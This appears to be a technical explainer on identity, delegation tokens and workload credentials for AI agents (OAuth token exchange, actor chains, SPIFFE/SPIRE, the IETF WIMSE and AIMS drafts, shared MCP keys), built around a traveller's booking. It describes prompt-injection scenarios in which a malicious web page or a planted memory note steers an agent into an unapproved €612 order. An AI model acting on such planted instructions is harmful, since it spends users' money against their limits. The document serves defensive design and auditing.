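Each digest depends on the one before it, so nobody can change trip-agent's step without changing every later digest. If the server now dropped trip-agent from the final token, pay-agent's signed proof would still list both agents, and an auditor with the proof could expose the change. Pay-agent's company would also find it hard to deny that its agent took part, unless someone had stolen the key.

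The draft also changes the rule about earlier actors. If a token has a special field, these stricter rules apply, and the airline can base its decision on the chain in the token. If the full chain is there, the airline could refuse an order that had passed through the banned trip-agent. Tokens without the field keep their ordinary RFC 8693 meaning.

Some companies won't want every recipient to see the whole chain, so Prasad and colleagues offer three levels of disclosure.

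| Disclosure | What the airline could see | Case that Prasad and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Trip-agent, then pay-agent | An emergency software fix in critical infrastructure, where each system must check who approved it |
| Subset | Whichever actors the server selects, or none | A company acquisition, where reviewers may not learn who else took part |
| Current actor only | Pay-agent | A bank's wire payments, where each control service needs to know only which service called it |

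Each level comes with or without the agents' signatures, which makes six profiles. The versions without signatures add common rules for extending the chain but still rely on the server's account. An agent's signature can cover only the steps disclosed to that agent, so if the server hid trip-agent from pay-agent, pay-agent's proof wouldn't include trip-agent.

### What the signatures cost

The agents need their own signing keys, and the login server needs a reliable record of which key belongs to which agent. The first agent makes an extra request to open the workflow, and every later handover requires another signature and check. Each token also grows because it has to hold the identifier, the profile name and the signed digest.

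Prasad and colleagues recommend tokens that last one to ten minutes, so Maya's half-hour token would last too long. They also suggest that the server accept a proof only within about 60 seconds of its signing, but the server could then reject a genuine proof from a machine whose clock is wrong.

The largest burden is keeping the evidence afterwards. The final token contains a digest but not the proofs themselves, so the airline can't tell from the digest alone what pay-agent signed. Someone has to store the proofs byte for byte, because even rearranging the fields would change the hash. They also have to keep the old public keys, because a proof from March can't be verified in a November dispute without the matching key. Prasad and colleagues want servers to keep all this at least until the longest-lived token has expired and a further audit period has passed.

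Even then, an agent and its own authorization server can collude to issue a false token, although the signed proofs make this easier to detect and demonstrate afterwards. The design also handles only a single line of actors. If trip-agent sent the same request to three payment agents at once, the server would issue three separate tokens, and an investigator would have to reconstruct the full set of delegations from the server's records.

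The chain of signatures also doesn't check the details of the order. Pay-agent signs for the airline as recipient, perhaps narrowed to a particular part of its service, but the standard fields have no place for a price. Unless someone adds a limit, a €612 order can arrive with every signature valid. A company could add its own limit for use within its systems. When a request passes to another company, the second server must preserve and enforce that limit or reject the request.

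Prasad and colleagues accept that plain token exchange is enough when one organisation runs everything behind one server and nobody will later need proof of each step. That probably covers an office assistant that moves meetings around an internal calendar. The extra work is much easier to justify for Maya's booking, which involves at least three companies and someone's money.

### Agreeing on what "sub" means

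Signatures on a delegation chain are of limited use if companies disagree about what the token's fields mean. Prasad and colleagues reserve the `sub` field for the party for whom the work is being done. However, the sample token at the end of their draft lists a planner service as both the subject and the current actor, so it is unclear who the work is for.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes how issuers use sub for people, service accounts, AI agents and other software, with no standard way to mark the difference. A hotel that assumes sub is always the customer could mistakenly open a loyalty account for trip-agent. The act claim began in token exchange, and the specifications for other kinds of token have their own conventions.

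Many systems omit the act claim and infer the agent from the client ID. McGuinness points out that this fails when one registration covers several agents. If the travel company runs trip-agent and refund-agent behind the same app, both have the same client ID. The inference also fails when a request passes through an intermediary or crosses into another company.

The actor profile gives each field one job. For Maya, the relevant part of a token might read:

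```
 "client_id": "travel-company-app",       registered application
 "sub":       "maya-4821",                whose authority
 "act": {
   "iss": "https://id.travel.example",    who assigned the name
   "sub": "trip-agent"                    who is acting
 }
```

The issuer within the act claim matters because anybody can call an agent "trip-agent". The airline has to treat the issuer and the name as a pair. It must treat two identifiers as different parties, however similar they look, unless a rule it has already configured matches them. If a request arrives without an explicit actor, the airline must not assume that the client application was acting.

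The profile adds a label for the kind of party a field identifies, so a service can apply one policy to people and another to AI agents. It lets servers publish whether they support these rules, so each pair of companies doesn't have to arrange it privately. It also defines how a system can exchange a bearer token for one that requires proof of possession and still identifies the agent.

McGuinness deliberately leaves each service to decide what an agent may do. The airline would know in a consistent way that trip-agent was acting for Maya, but would still have to decide whether the agent may book a flight for her. This division seems right, since an airline and a hospital could agree on how to name an agent without agreeing on what to allow it to do.

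The companion draft *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) defines a signed token that identifies one running instance of a client application. Replica 2 could present this as its actor token. Another companion draft, on actor proofs (IETF archive, July 2026), has each visible actor sign its own part in the chain, much as Prasad and colleagues propose.

### From an employer's login to an airline's internal systems

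Most of the examples so far have relied on the airline's own login server. McGuinness describes a business trip in which the traveller signs in with her employer instead, and the request then goes from the employer to a travel provider and on to the provider's internal services. If Maya is the traveller and the airline is the provider, three signed tokens are issued after she logs in.

| Token | Who issues it | Subject | Current actor | Who accepts it |
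|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity assertion grant (ID-JAG) | Employer's login server | Maya | Trip-agent | Airline's login server |
| Access token | Airline's login server | Maya | Trip-agent | Airline's booking tool |
| Transaction token | Airline's transaction token service | Maya | Booking tool | Airline's inventory service |

The ID-JAG carries Maya's identity between the two organisations. She signs in at work, and trip-agent exchanges the resulting ID token for a grant addressed to the airline. The airline's server checks the grant and issues its own access token, so the airline still sets the scope and expiry time. But the airline has to trust the employer's server. An intruder who controlled that server could obtain grants for any employee whose account the airline accepts.

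The basic ID-JAG specification allows trip-agent to submit an actor token, but leaves it to later specifications, such as McGuinness's profile, to define how a server should check that token and what act claim should result. Two companies that adopted only the basic version could therefore transfer Maya's identity between them but would have no shared way to identify trip-agent.

The booking tool exchanges Maya's access token for a transaction token that the airline's internal services accept. Without this exchange, the booking tool might forward her access token to the inventory service, and every internal service along the way would hold a token that also works at the booking tool.

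For agents, McGuinness adds the same act claim to this internal token. The booking tool becomes the current actor, and trip-agent moves to the inner claim. If the inventory service logs the whole token, the log will show that the request from the airline's booking tool began with trip-agent and Maya. Logging only the immediate caller would not distinguish this reservation from others, because the booking tool reserves every seat the airline sells online.

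### Drafts, standards and products

Anybody can post an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless the authors update it. Authors can put a working group's name at the top of an individual draft if they want that group to discuss it. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft named a working group that never adopted it. The file name is more reliable, since adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf". Neither individual nor adopted drafts are finished standards.

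| Document | Status | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Published standard | January 2020 |
| Identity chaining, for carrying a user's identity between organisations | Working-group draft | Version 14, 2 June 2026 |
| ID-JAG | Working-group draft | Still a draft in April 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft | Still a draft in April 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains | Individual draft | 15 June 2026; expires 17 December |
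| Actor profile | Individual draft | 30 April 2026; expires 1 November |
| WSO2's on-behalf-of extension | Expired individual draft | 25 August 2025 |

The parts that carry a user's identity between systems are therefore further along than the parts that identify the agent. The adopted drafts could still change before publication, and working groups might never adopt the individual ones. Prasad and colleagues addressed their April version to a different IETF group, SPICE, and brought the proposal to the OAuth group in June. The IETF tracker lists McGuinness's actor profile as last updated in April, so it will expire at the start of November unless a new version appears.

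Support in identity products, such as those from Microsoft and Okta, is harder to judge. A vendor can truthfully claim to support RFC 8693 while issuing only tokens that omit the agent, because the standard covers impersonation as well as delegation. A customer can check by asking for a decoded token and looking for the `act` claim.

An airline can log both the user and the agent now, without waiting for the drafts. Its login server can require an actor token in every exchange, put the agent in the act claim, and reject any extension of the expiry time that Maya approved. This would work well for trip-agent's direct calls. For the order that comes through pay-agent, the airline would know that pay-agent sent it and would have its own server's record that trip-agent came first.

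## Workload identity for agents: SPIFFE and the IETF's AIMS draft

Token exchange lets the airline log trip-agent's name, but trip-agent first has to prove the name is its own. It usually does this with a password or API key stored in a configuration file. The travel company could move the key into an encrypted vault, but trip-agent would then need a second secret to open the vault, and somebody would have to store that too.

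Workload identity avoids this regress. A workload is a running piece of software. It gets its identity based on evidence about where and how it runs, and the machine it runs on can supply most of that evidence. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used set of open standards for such identities. Trip-agent's SPIFFE ID might be `spiffe://travel.example/trip-agent`. The first part, "travel.example", names the trust domain, which is all the software that gets its identities from the travel company's issuer. SPIRE is open-source software that issues these identities.

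### How trip-agent gets a certificate

A SPIRE installation has a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on every machine where workloads run, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains. SPIRE's developers call the helper an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI.

An administrator first registers trip-agent with the server. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, each entry has a SPIFFE ID, a parent ID that determines which machines may obtain it, and one or more selectors, which are conditions the software must meet. The travel company runs trip-agent on Kubernetes, which starts and supervises containers (packaged programs with the files they need) across many machines. Its entry might be:

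```
SPIFFE ID   spiffe://travel.example/trip-agent
parent ID   spiffe://travel.example/booking-machines
selectors   k8s:ns:booking       in the cluster's "booking" area
            k8s:sa:trip-agent    under the "trip-agent" service account
```

Replica 2 then gets its identity in six steps.

1. The helper proves to the server that it is on a legitimate machine. SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, a vendor's guide, lists three kinds of evidence: data from the cloud provider, readings from a security chip, and a Kubernetes service account token. The server can check such a token with Kubernetes itself, according to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*. It then issues the helper its own identity. This step is called node attestation.

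2. The server sends the helper the registration entries for workloads that may run on that machine.

3. Replica 2 starts and connects to the helper through a local socket. It presents no credential. Instead, as the certificate vendor Evertrust describes, the operating system's kernel supplies the process number and user account of the program at the other end. Replica 2 can't change these by typing a different name into its request.

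4. The helper looks up that process. It can find out which service account the process runs under and which container image it came from. This is workload attestation.

5. The helper compares the results with the entries. If both selectors match, the server signs a certificate that links trip-agent's SPIFFE ID to a public key, and replica 2 receives the certificate and the matching private key.

6. The helper fetches a new certificate before the old one expires. Replica 2 doesn't have to restart, as KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*, a training course, points out.

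By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its JWTs five minutes, but operators can change both lifetimes. If replica 2 starts at 08:50, its first certificate expires at 09:50, and the helper normally replaces it about halfway through. A thief who copied the certificate and key at 09:14 could use them for another 36 minutes, whereas an API key copied from a configuration file might still work the following year.

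The private key is still a secret, but nobody has to put it in a file. This greatly reduces the risk from careless storage but helps much less against an intruder who can run code inside replica 2's container. That intruder doesn't need to copy the key, because the helper will supply a new one whenever the old one expires. The travel company also has to guard its Kubernetes accounts, because anyone who can start a container in the booking area under the trip-agent service account gets a genuine certificate for trip-agent, with the same SPIFFE ID that all three replicas share.

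To check the certificate, the airline needs the public keys of travel.example's issuer. SPIRE supplies these automatically to software inside the travel company, but two separate companies have to arrange to share them. According to the minutes of a July 2026 meeting of the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group, two engineers proposed that each trust domain publish its keys in a standard metadata document. Administrators would then need to exchange fewer emails, but the airline would still have to decide whether it trusts the company behind travel.example.

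### The argument that agents are workloads

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this machinery for AI agents. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The draft is called AIMS, short for Agent Identity Management System, which is its term for all the functions an organisation needs to manage an agent's identity and permissions.

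AIMS isn't a new protocol. According to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim June 03 2026*, its authors complained at the meeting about a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols and argued that AI is software, so nobody has to start from scratch. One of them wrote in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2026), by Ni and Liu of Huawei, makes a similar proposal.

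Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with a language model and a set of tools until some condition ends the task. Trip-agent's program sends Maya's request and its list of tools to the model. The model returns a choice, such as a fare search, and the program runs the search and sends back the results. This repeats until the model or the program stops it. Under this definition, the language model is a service that the workload calls, much like the airline's fare search.

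The draft arranges the work in layers, each of which relies on the ones above it in this table.

| Layer | Purpose | Maya's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Give the agent one stable name | `spiffe://travel.example/trip-agent` |
| Credentials | Link the name to a key | Replica 2's certificate |
| Provisioning | Issue and renew the credentials | SPIRE's six steps |
| Authentication | Prove the name to another party | Replica 2 shows the airline's login server that it has the private key |
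| Authorization | Decide what the agent may do | The login server issues a token for Maya's account |
| Monitoring and remediation | Record actions and withdraw access | The booking service learns that Maya has cancelled her approval |

Policy and compliance apply to every layer, but the draft leaves the format of the policies and the criteria for compliance to each organisation.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they work for any holder, contain no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. All four criticisms seem right. Anthropic and OpenAI now let software access their models with a workload identity instead of an API key, a change Kasselman welcomed in the IETF's June 2026 chat log. Trip-agent could therefore call its language model without a stored key.

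The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credential. For example, the model returns "book flight 217", and ordinary code attaches the token and sends the order. A malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing a key that was never in its context, but it can still influence which flight the model chooses. A June 2026 reply on the WIMSE mailing list discusses separating the component that uses credentials from a planner that a prompt injection has manipulated. Unless that component also checks the order against a limit, it will carry out whatever the manipulated planner requests.

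### Where OAuth comes in

The certificate proves trip-agent's name but gives it no access to Maya's account. Kasselman and colleagues use the ordinary OAuth login to grant that access. When trip-agent exchanges the login code for an access token, it authenticates with its workload credential instead of a stored client password. The access token lists trip-agent in the `client_id` field and Maya in `sub`.

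McGuinness's objection to client IDs is that one registration can cover several agents. The objection is weaker if each agent's SPIFFE ID is its client ID, because trip-agent and refund-agent would then appear under different names. But a client ID identifies only one party, so it can't show that trip-agent handed the payment to pay-agent. In the June chat, Kasselman suggested that the act claim might help fill a gap.

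The rule on confirmations would affect Maya more directly. Suppose only the €612 flight is left, and trip-agent asks her in the chat whether to book it. Under the draft, her "yes" isn't enough, and trip-agent must get her approval through the authorization server, which could send a notification to her phone. This is a good rule, because the airline can't see the chat, and a faulty or dishonest app could report a "yes" that Maya never gave. Kasselman and colleagues suggest CIBA, a protocol that lets an application start such a request, but they concede that it doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task.

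If Maya changed her mind at 09:05, the monitoring layer would improve her chances of stopping the 09:14 booking. AIMS recommends the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets one system notify others that a session has ended or an account looks compromised. A service that receives such a signal must stop using the withdrawn token without undue delay, so the booking would fail. But subscribing to the signals is optional. An airline that never subscribed would accept the token until it expired at 09:30 and could still comply with the draft.

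How to express the €400 limit as a permission remains unsolved. Kasselman and colleagues call Maya's request a "mission" and expect a planning step to translate it into permissions, but they leave the method out of scope.

The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft. At the July meeting, several people supported adopting it, including two of its authors. Kasselman also co-chairs the group, but the other chair, Justin Richer, announced the call for adoption. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's tracker listed Kasselman and colleagues' version 03, dated 6 July, as replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The text is still a draft, and its authors intended it to be informational.

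### When a proxy sits in the middle

Replica 2 can prove its identity when it opens a connection. In mutually authenticated TLS, an extension of the encryption that protects ordinary websites, each end presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. If replica 2 connects directly to the booking service, every order on that connection comes from a program with trip-agent's key.

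Large services rarely accept connections that directly. The airline probably has a gateway that receives all incoming traffic, decrypts it, and opens a second connection to the booking service. The booking service therefore receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The gateway can add a line such as "caller: trip-agent", but the booking service can't verify it. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload to Workload* (2025) justifies protecting each message individually on the grounds that many deployments can't keep one encrypted connection from end to end.

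WIMSE's answer is a pair of tokens. The first, the workload identity token, is one of two credentials in the IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026); the other is a certificate for use in connections. The travel company's identity server signs the token, which links trip-agent's name to a public key:

```
 "sub": "spiffe://travel.example/trip-agent"
 "cnf": (replica 2's public key)
 "exp": 1791366600                   expires at 09:50 UTC
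```

Anyone who copied this token would have only half of what they need. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2025), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, specify the other half. Replica 2 signs a proof token for the order with its private key:

```
 "aud": "https://api.airline.example"
 "exp": 1791364522                   expires at 09:15:22 UTC
 "jti": "e41c-77"                    serial number
 "wth": "5d0a..."                    digest of the identity token
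```

In the earlier notation, this is:

proof = Sign(*sk*(replica 2), audience, expiry, serial number, *H*(identity token))

The gateway forwards both tokens with the order. The booking service verifies the identity token with the travel company's public key, then uses replica 2's public key from that token to verify the proof. It also recomputes the digest and checks the audience and expiry time. It can then conclude that a program with trip-agent's key made this proof for the airline within about the last minute, even though the gateway ended the original connection.

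The proof isn't tied to the encrypted connection, so somebody at the gateway could copy the whole message and resend it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and a check for repeated serial numbers. The booking service would have to store "e41c-77" until 09:15:22 and reject a second order with that number. The proof can also include digests of other tokens in the request. If it included the digest of Maya's token, nobody could reuse the proof with another customer's token.

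None of the fields above covers the price, so a dishonest gateway could change €389 to €889 in the order without invalidating the proof. WIMSE has a second method for this case, based on HTTP Message Signatures. Replica 2 signs parts of the web request itself, including a digest of its contents, so any change to the price would break the signature. But some gateways rewrite requests for harmless reasons, such as changing an address to an internal one, and this can break a signature too. In July, the editors presented a change that puts the intended recipient in the signature's own parameters, so that this information survives when a proxy rewrites the address.

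The HTTP signature looks like the better choice for Maya's booking, since disputes will be about the amount. A proof token may be enough for a fare search, where nobody gains much by altering the request.

These specifications are nearly finished. In July, the credentials draft was in the group's last round of review, and its authors hoped to finish before the next IETF meeting in San Francisco. According to the IETF's mailing-list archive, version 02 of the proof token draft was under discussion in late August, and the HTTP signatures draft was in a last round of review in early September.

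### Kagenti's separate credentials

Red Hat's Kagenti, an open-source platform for running agents on Kubernetes, is a working example of workload identity for agents. It identifies the calling service with credentials from SPIRE and the user with separate credentials from Keycloak, an open-source login server.

In Maya's case, the booking service would receive one credential for trip-agent and another for Maya, and could apply a rule to each. Trip-agent may search and book but never change a password, and Maya may use only her own account. An order must satisfy both rules. If trip-agent had no token for Maya, its certificate alone wouldn't give it access to her account. As long as the booking service always requires both credentials, it could also refuse a request from a thief who had Maya's token but no workload credential.

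The separation also makes the log easier to read. The service credential supports the name "trip-agent", and the user credential supports "maya". Each credential has its own issuer and expiry time. The travel company can shut down trip-agent without cancelling Maya's login.

But two valid credentials don't prove that one party authorized the other. Refund-agent also has a genuine identity from the travel company. If it obtained Maya's token, it could present the token with its own certificate, and both signatures would be valid. The booking service would need a link between the token and the certificate, such as an act claim in Maya's token, to see that she had approved only trip-agent.

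### What the container's identity leaves out

Some members of the WIMSE group doubted that agents are workloads. At the July meeting, one participant refused to support AIMS at that stage because, in his view, it conflated definitions, and another asked whether the group could separate the agent from the workload. A third asked whether something with only a client ID and a password counts as a workload. That question matters in practice because many agents today have only those credentials.

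The more serious objection is that SPIRE doesn't check everything that affects which flight trip-agent chooses. Replica 2's selectors cover the machine, the service account and perhaps the container image, and replica 2 can lose its identity if any of these change. But the choice also depends on things outside the image. Somebody at the travel company could change the instructions in the company's database from "find the cheapest flight" to "prefer our partner airline". The company that hosts the language model could replace it with a new version overnight. Trip-agent's memory might contain a note in which Maya is mixed up with a customer who flies business class. In each case, SPIRE would issue the same certificate for the same SPIFFE ID.

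A conventional program has this problem too, since its behaviour can depend on a database or a remote service, but an agent has it to a much greater degree. An airline's engineers can read a payment program's code and predict what it will do with an order, but they can't predict trip-agent's behaviour this way, because its code may be little more than a loop that sends text to a model and carries out the reply.

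AIMS allows for broader evidence. The February 2026 version by Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho had a separate layer for attestation. By July, attestation had become part of provisioning under the name "posture assessment", which can include the agent's software, its configuration and statements from its operator. An issuer can refuse a credential or shorten its lifetime based on this evidence, but the draft doesn't require any particular kind. One company could require hardware measurements while another accepts its administrator's word, and the airline might receive credentials from both that look much the same.

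Even good evidence may not reach the airline. At the July meeting, Tirumaleswar Reddy pointed out that attestation attached to a TLS connection stops at the proxy, as the certificate does. He and Nathanael Ritz proposed two new headers to carry the evidence and the result of checking it in the web request. Other participants objected that the evidence needs a link to the session and that combining evidence about a platform with evidence about a key is very complex.

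*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) focuses more on the agent's own identity than on the container. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and doesn't represent the company's position. It concerns platforms where a customer may have a separate agent for every project or chat channel. The person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to issue credentials at the services it will use, so all the agents end up sharing one credential.

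Carleton defines an agent as a hosted workload with its own identifier, context and configuration. The platform gives each agent a random-looking identifier that never changes and never passes to another agent. It signs a short-lived statement containing the identifier and properties such as the agent's name and team. The customer's administrator configures each service once to trust the platform's issuer for that customer. After this, a new agent can get an access token on its first visit to a service without any registration.

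This gets closer to what Maya means by "the agent" than a container image does, because two agents with different instructions have different identifiers even if they share a machine. But the service has to rely entirely on the platform's claims, because the draft excludes evidence about the running software. The signed statement is also a bearer token, and the draft leaves proof of possession for later. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it wouldn't show that an agent was acting for Maya.

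### Adding signatures of the code and the model

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, answers the objection more directly by proposing to bind a short-lived identity to signatures of the agent's code and model. For trip-agent, the travel company would sign each release of its program, and the model's publisher would sign a digest of the weights. Before issuing a one-hour credential, the identity server would verify both signatures and check that replica 2 had loaded those exact files. The airline could then trace an order to a particular release and model.

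The table tests this idea against several ways in which Maya could end up with the €612 ticket.

| What went wrong | Would the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaced trip-agent's code before it started | Yes |
| An intruder replaced model weights on the travel company's machine | Yes, if the server measures the files that the program loads |
| A hosting company switched to another model behind its API | No, unless the hosting company supplies signed evidence of its own |
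| An employee changed the instructions in the database | Only if the signed release includes the instructions |
| Trip-agent's memory confused Maya with another customer | No |
| A web page contained a malicious instruction | No |
| The model misread "at most €400" as a limit per leg | No |

The first two rows matter because a swapped program or model could affect every customer at once. The check would also help the travel company investigate problems. If 30 customers complained on Friday and all their orders came from the same release, the company could examine that release first. Without such a record, it would have to work out from its deployment history what each replica was running at the time.

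The third row is a serious weakness, which attestation in OIDC-A shares. The travel company can sign a configuration file specifying which remote model trip-agent should use, but this shows only what the company requested. A measurement from the hosting company would be better evidence, but the hosting company would have to link it to the specific reply that led to the order.

The check also misses changes made after the measurement. If the server measures replica 2 at 08:50 and an intruder alters the running program at 09:05, the credential stays valid until 09:50. Shorter credential lifetimes reduce this gap only if the server measures the program again at each renewal.

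The travel company could extend the idea to the fourth row by adding a digest of trip-agent's instructions and tool list to the credential. An edit to the instructions would then require a new credential, and the airline or an auditor could see that something had changed. This seems practical because a company changes its instructions perhaps once a week. It wouldn't work for Maya's messages, the memory or the web pages, which can change several times a minute, so evidence about those has to go into a record of each action.

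## One credential, many agents: shared keys, replicas and copies

SPIRE gives Maya's three replicas the same name, but at least that name belongs to trip-agent. Many agents don't have even that. Suppose the travel company gets hotel prices from a supplier that accepts only API keys. An engineer creates one key and puts it in the settings of trip-agent, refund-agent and a script that checks prices every night. The supplier's log might then contain this:

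```
09:12:40  hotel search       key=travel-co-7
09:12:41  hotel search       key=travel-co-7
09:12:43  booking cancelled  key=travel-co-7
```

The three replicas, refund-agent and the script all hold the key, so any of the five could have cancelled the booking. If the cancellation was a mistake, the supplier can disable the key, but that stops all five programs. On a busy morning the company would probably leave the key active and risk another mistaken cancellation.

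Engineers often have little choice about using such keys. Many services that people want to connect to a language model don't support OAuth, according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) by the security firm Trail of Bits. The connection usually runs through an MCP server, a program that offers the model tools such as "search hotels" and makes the calls to the service. Trail of Bits found that the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts), which often come from a configuration file.

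### How common static keys are

The most widely quoted figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which found that 53% of open-source MCP servers rely on static API keys or access tokens, which are usually long-lived, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Skverer works at Astrix, which sells tools for managing agents' credentials.

The team searched GitHub, the largest public collection of source code. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so they split the search by programming language and by distinctive strings, such as the name of a configuration file for Claude's desktop app. They sorted the results by popularity and collected 5,205 repositories. They then used a language model to read each repository's README, which explains how to install the software, and classify the credentials by type.

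About 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real MCP server, which leaves roughly 3,600 servers rather than the 5,200 in the headline. The model also couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. The main result would hold even if all of these used OAuth, with static credentials still leading by 53% to 35%. Among servers with an identified type, static credentials were about six times as common as OAuth.

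The study is weaker as evidence about what companies do. It counts an abandoned hobby project the same as a server with thousands of users, and a README describes how to set up the software, not how anyone has set it up. The data is also a year old, and it covers the type of credential rather than how many agents share one. A careful engineer could create a separate static key for each of the travel company's five programs. The 53% therefore shows how many servers make sharing easy, and the proportion of agents that actually share a key could be higher or lower.

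The two kinds of static credential also leave different traces in logs. Skverer describes an API key as a string with no direct relation to an identity, whereas a personal access token belongs to a user and carries that user's access. If an engineer called Tom gives trip-agent one of his personal access tokens, the service will log trip-agent's calls as Tom's, even when he isn't working.

Astrix released a free tool with the study that fetches keys from an encrypted vault when an MCP server starts, so the keys are no longer stored in files. Skverer acknowledges that the keys can still be long-lived and too broad. Programs can also still share them. If five programs fetch "travel-co-7" from the vault, the supplier's log still shows the same key for all five.

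### One name or three?

Giving trip-agent its own OAuth client ID separates it from refund-agent. The travel company then has to decide whether replicas 1, 2 and 3 should share that ID.

Replicas share a name for good reasons. Maya approved trip-agent, and she has never heard of the container that started at 08:50. The company adds replicas when traffic rises and removes them at night. If each replica were a separate client, it would have to register with the airline, and Maya might have to approve a new client after a machine restarted. The airline would also have to update its rules about trip-agent, such as "may book but may not change passwords", several times a day.

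Replicas that run the same software have different histories. One replica may have read a web page with a planted instruction that the others never saw. *Client instances are actors not new clients*, a post on McGuinness's blog, describes fleets in which containers start and stop continuously, often on a customer's machines, and can create sub-agents of their own. If a token names only the client, an investigator can't find out which instance acted, with what key, or on whose authority.

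A company can use the same client ID for all replicas and still identify each one by naming it as the actor in the token. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026) describes how this would work.

1. The travel company registers trip-agent once with the airline's login server. The registration lists the issuers that may vouch for trip-agent's instances. SPIRE could be one of them, although the company would first have to give each replica its own SPIFFE ID.

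2. When replica 2 starts, an issuer signs a statement that links its name to its public key.

3. Replica 2 sends this statement to the login server along with the code from Maya's approval.

4. The server checks the issuer against the list and returns an access token that works only with replica 2's key.

The relevant part of the token might be:

```
 "sub":       "maya-4821",                  whose authority
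 "client_id": "trip-agent",                 same for all replicas
 "act": {
   "iss": "https://id.travel.example",      who named the instance
   "sub": "https://id.travel.example/instances/r2-7c1e"
 },
 "cnf":       (digest of replica 2's public key)
```

A second draft, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), adapts this for AI agents. Each instance keeps the same ID for its whole life. The issuer must not give that ID to another instance while it is still in use or matters for an audit. The ID must not be derived from the instance's key, so replica 2 can replace its key at 09:50 and keep its ID. The issuer can also identify the agent's main model in the statement.

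Once a client has registered for this profile, the login server must refuse any covered request for a new token that lacks evidence identifying the instance. Otherwise replica 2 could leave out its ID and receive an ordinary token for trip-agent. Sub-agents must also present their own evidence, and the instance that started them stays in the token's list of actors. So if someone takes over replica 2 and uses it to start ten payment agents, all ten tokens can be traced to replica 2.

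McGuinness defines an instance broadly, as a session, a task or a running program. The travel company could therefore name replica 2 or, more precisely, Maya's session within replica 2. Naming the session would distinguish it from those of the forty other customers sharing the process. But the keys for all those sessions would probably be in the same memory, so an intruder who got into the process could use any of them.

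How much the airline can conclude depends on who names the instances. McGuinness distinguishes three cases: the platform running the agents vouches for them, hardware supplies evidence about their environment, or an independent party vouches for them. The last two are stronger, and a platform must not present its own word as either of them. If the travel company names its own replicas, its engineers can use the names to find and stop replica 2. In a dispute, however, those names give the airline only the company's own record of which of its programs was at fault.

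Both documents are individual drafts. The general draft expires on 25 December 2026 and the agent draft on 5 January 2027, unless McGuinness updates them.

### What the company can switch off

Suppose replica 2 books the €389 flight at 09:14, then reads the malicious page and orders the €612 ticket at 09:21. An engineer at the travel company notices at 09:23.

| Design | What the log identifies for the €612 order | What revoking the credential stops | What keeps running |
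|---|---|---|---|
| One API key for several agents | The travel company | Every program with the key | Nothing that needs the key |
| One identity for trip-agent | Maya and trip-agent | All three replicas | Refund-agent |
| A separate identity for each replica, with no common name | Maya and replica 2 | Replica 2 | Replicas 1 and 3, and any replacement with a new name |
| One client ID plus an instance ID | Maya, trip-agent and replica 2 | Replica 2 alone, or all three | Replicas 1 and 3, if the engineer stops only replica 2 |

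At 09:23 the engineer doesn't know what caused the order. If the cause was something replica 2 read, stopping replica 2 is enough. If somebody changed the instructions in the company's database, the other two replicas will make the same mistake with the next customer. With the combined design, the engineer can stop replica 2 immediately and then shut down trip-agent if another bad order appears. If all three replicas shared one identity, the engineer would have to either stop every customer's booking or wait.

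Stopping replica 2 may only help briefly, though, because Kubernetes normally replaces a stopped container, and the replacement gets a new instance ID. If trip-agent keeps its memory in a shared database, the new replica could load the planted instruction and order the ticket again under an ID that nobody has revoked. The engineer therefore has to remove the instruction from memory as well as revoke the old ID.

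Replica 2 may also already hold an access token. McGuinness has the login server record which issuer and instance each token belongs to, so that it can revoke one instance's tokens. But if the booking service checks only signatures and expiry times, replica 2 can keep using its token until it expires at 09:30.

For the €400 limit, by contrast, the airline has to keep one running total for Maya's whole approval. If it kept a separate total for each replica, the three could spend €1,200 between them.

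All of this assumes that each replica has its own private key. With one shared key, the instance IDs are just labels.

### The question at IETF 127

The ambiguity behind these designs came up at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026, where the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) recounts a discussion there of the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers. She thinks people in the field haven't always been precise about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one instance of it. She doesn't report a decision.

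For a long time, OAuth could manage without an identifier for each instance of a client. When the client was a photo-printing website, the user and the service could learn most of what they wanted to know from the website's name, and it rarely mattered which server handled a request. With an AI agent such as a travel company's trip-agent, it can matter a lot which replica handles the request, because one replica may have instructions in its context that nobody at the company wrote.

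Flanagan also doubts that every service needs to know all of this. A service can check that an agent has authority, for example, without learning who granted it. Her main worry is privacy, because an agent's requests can reveal a person's goals and constraints as well as the pages they visit. In her example, a traveller needs a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

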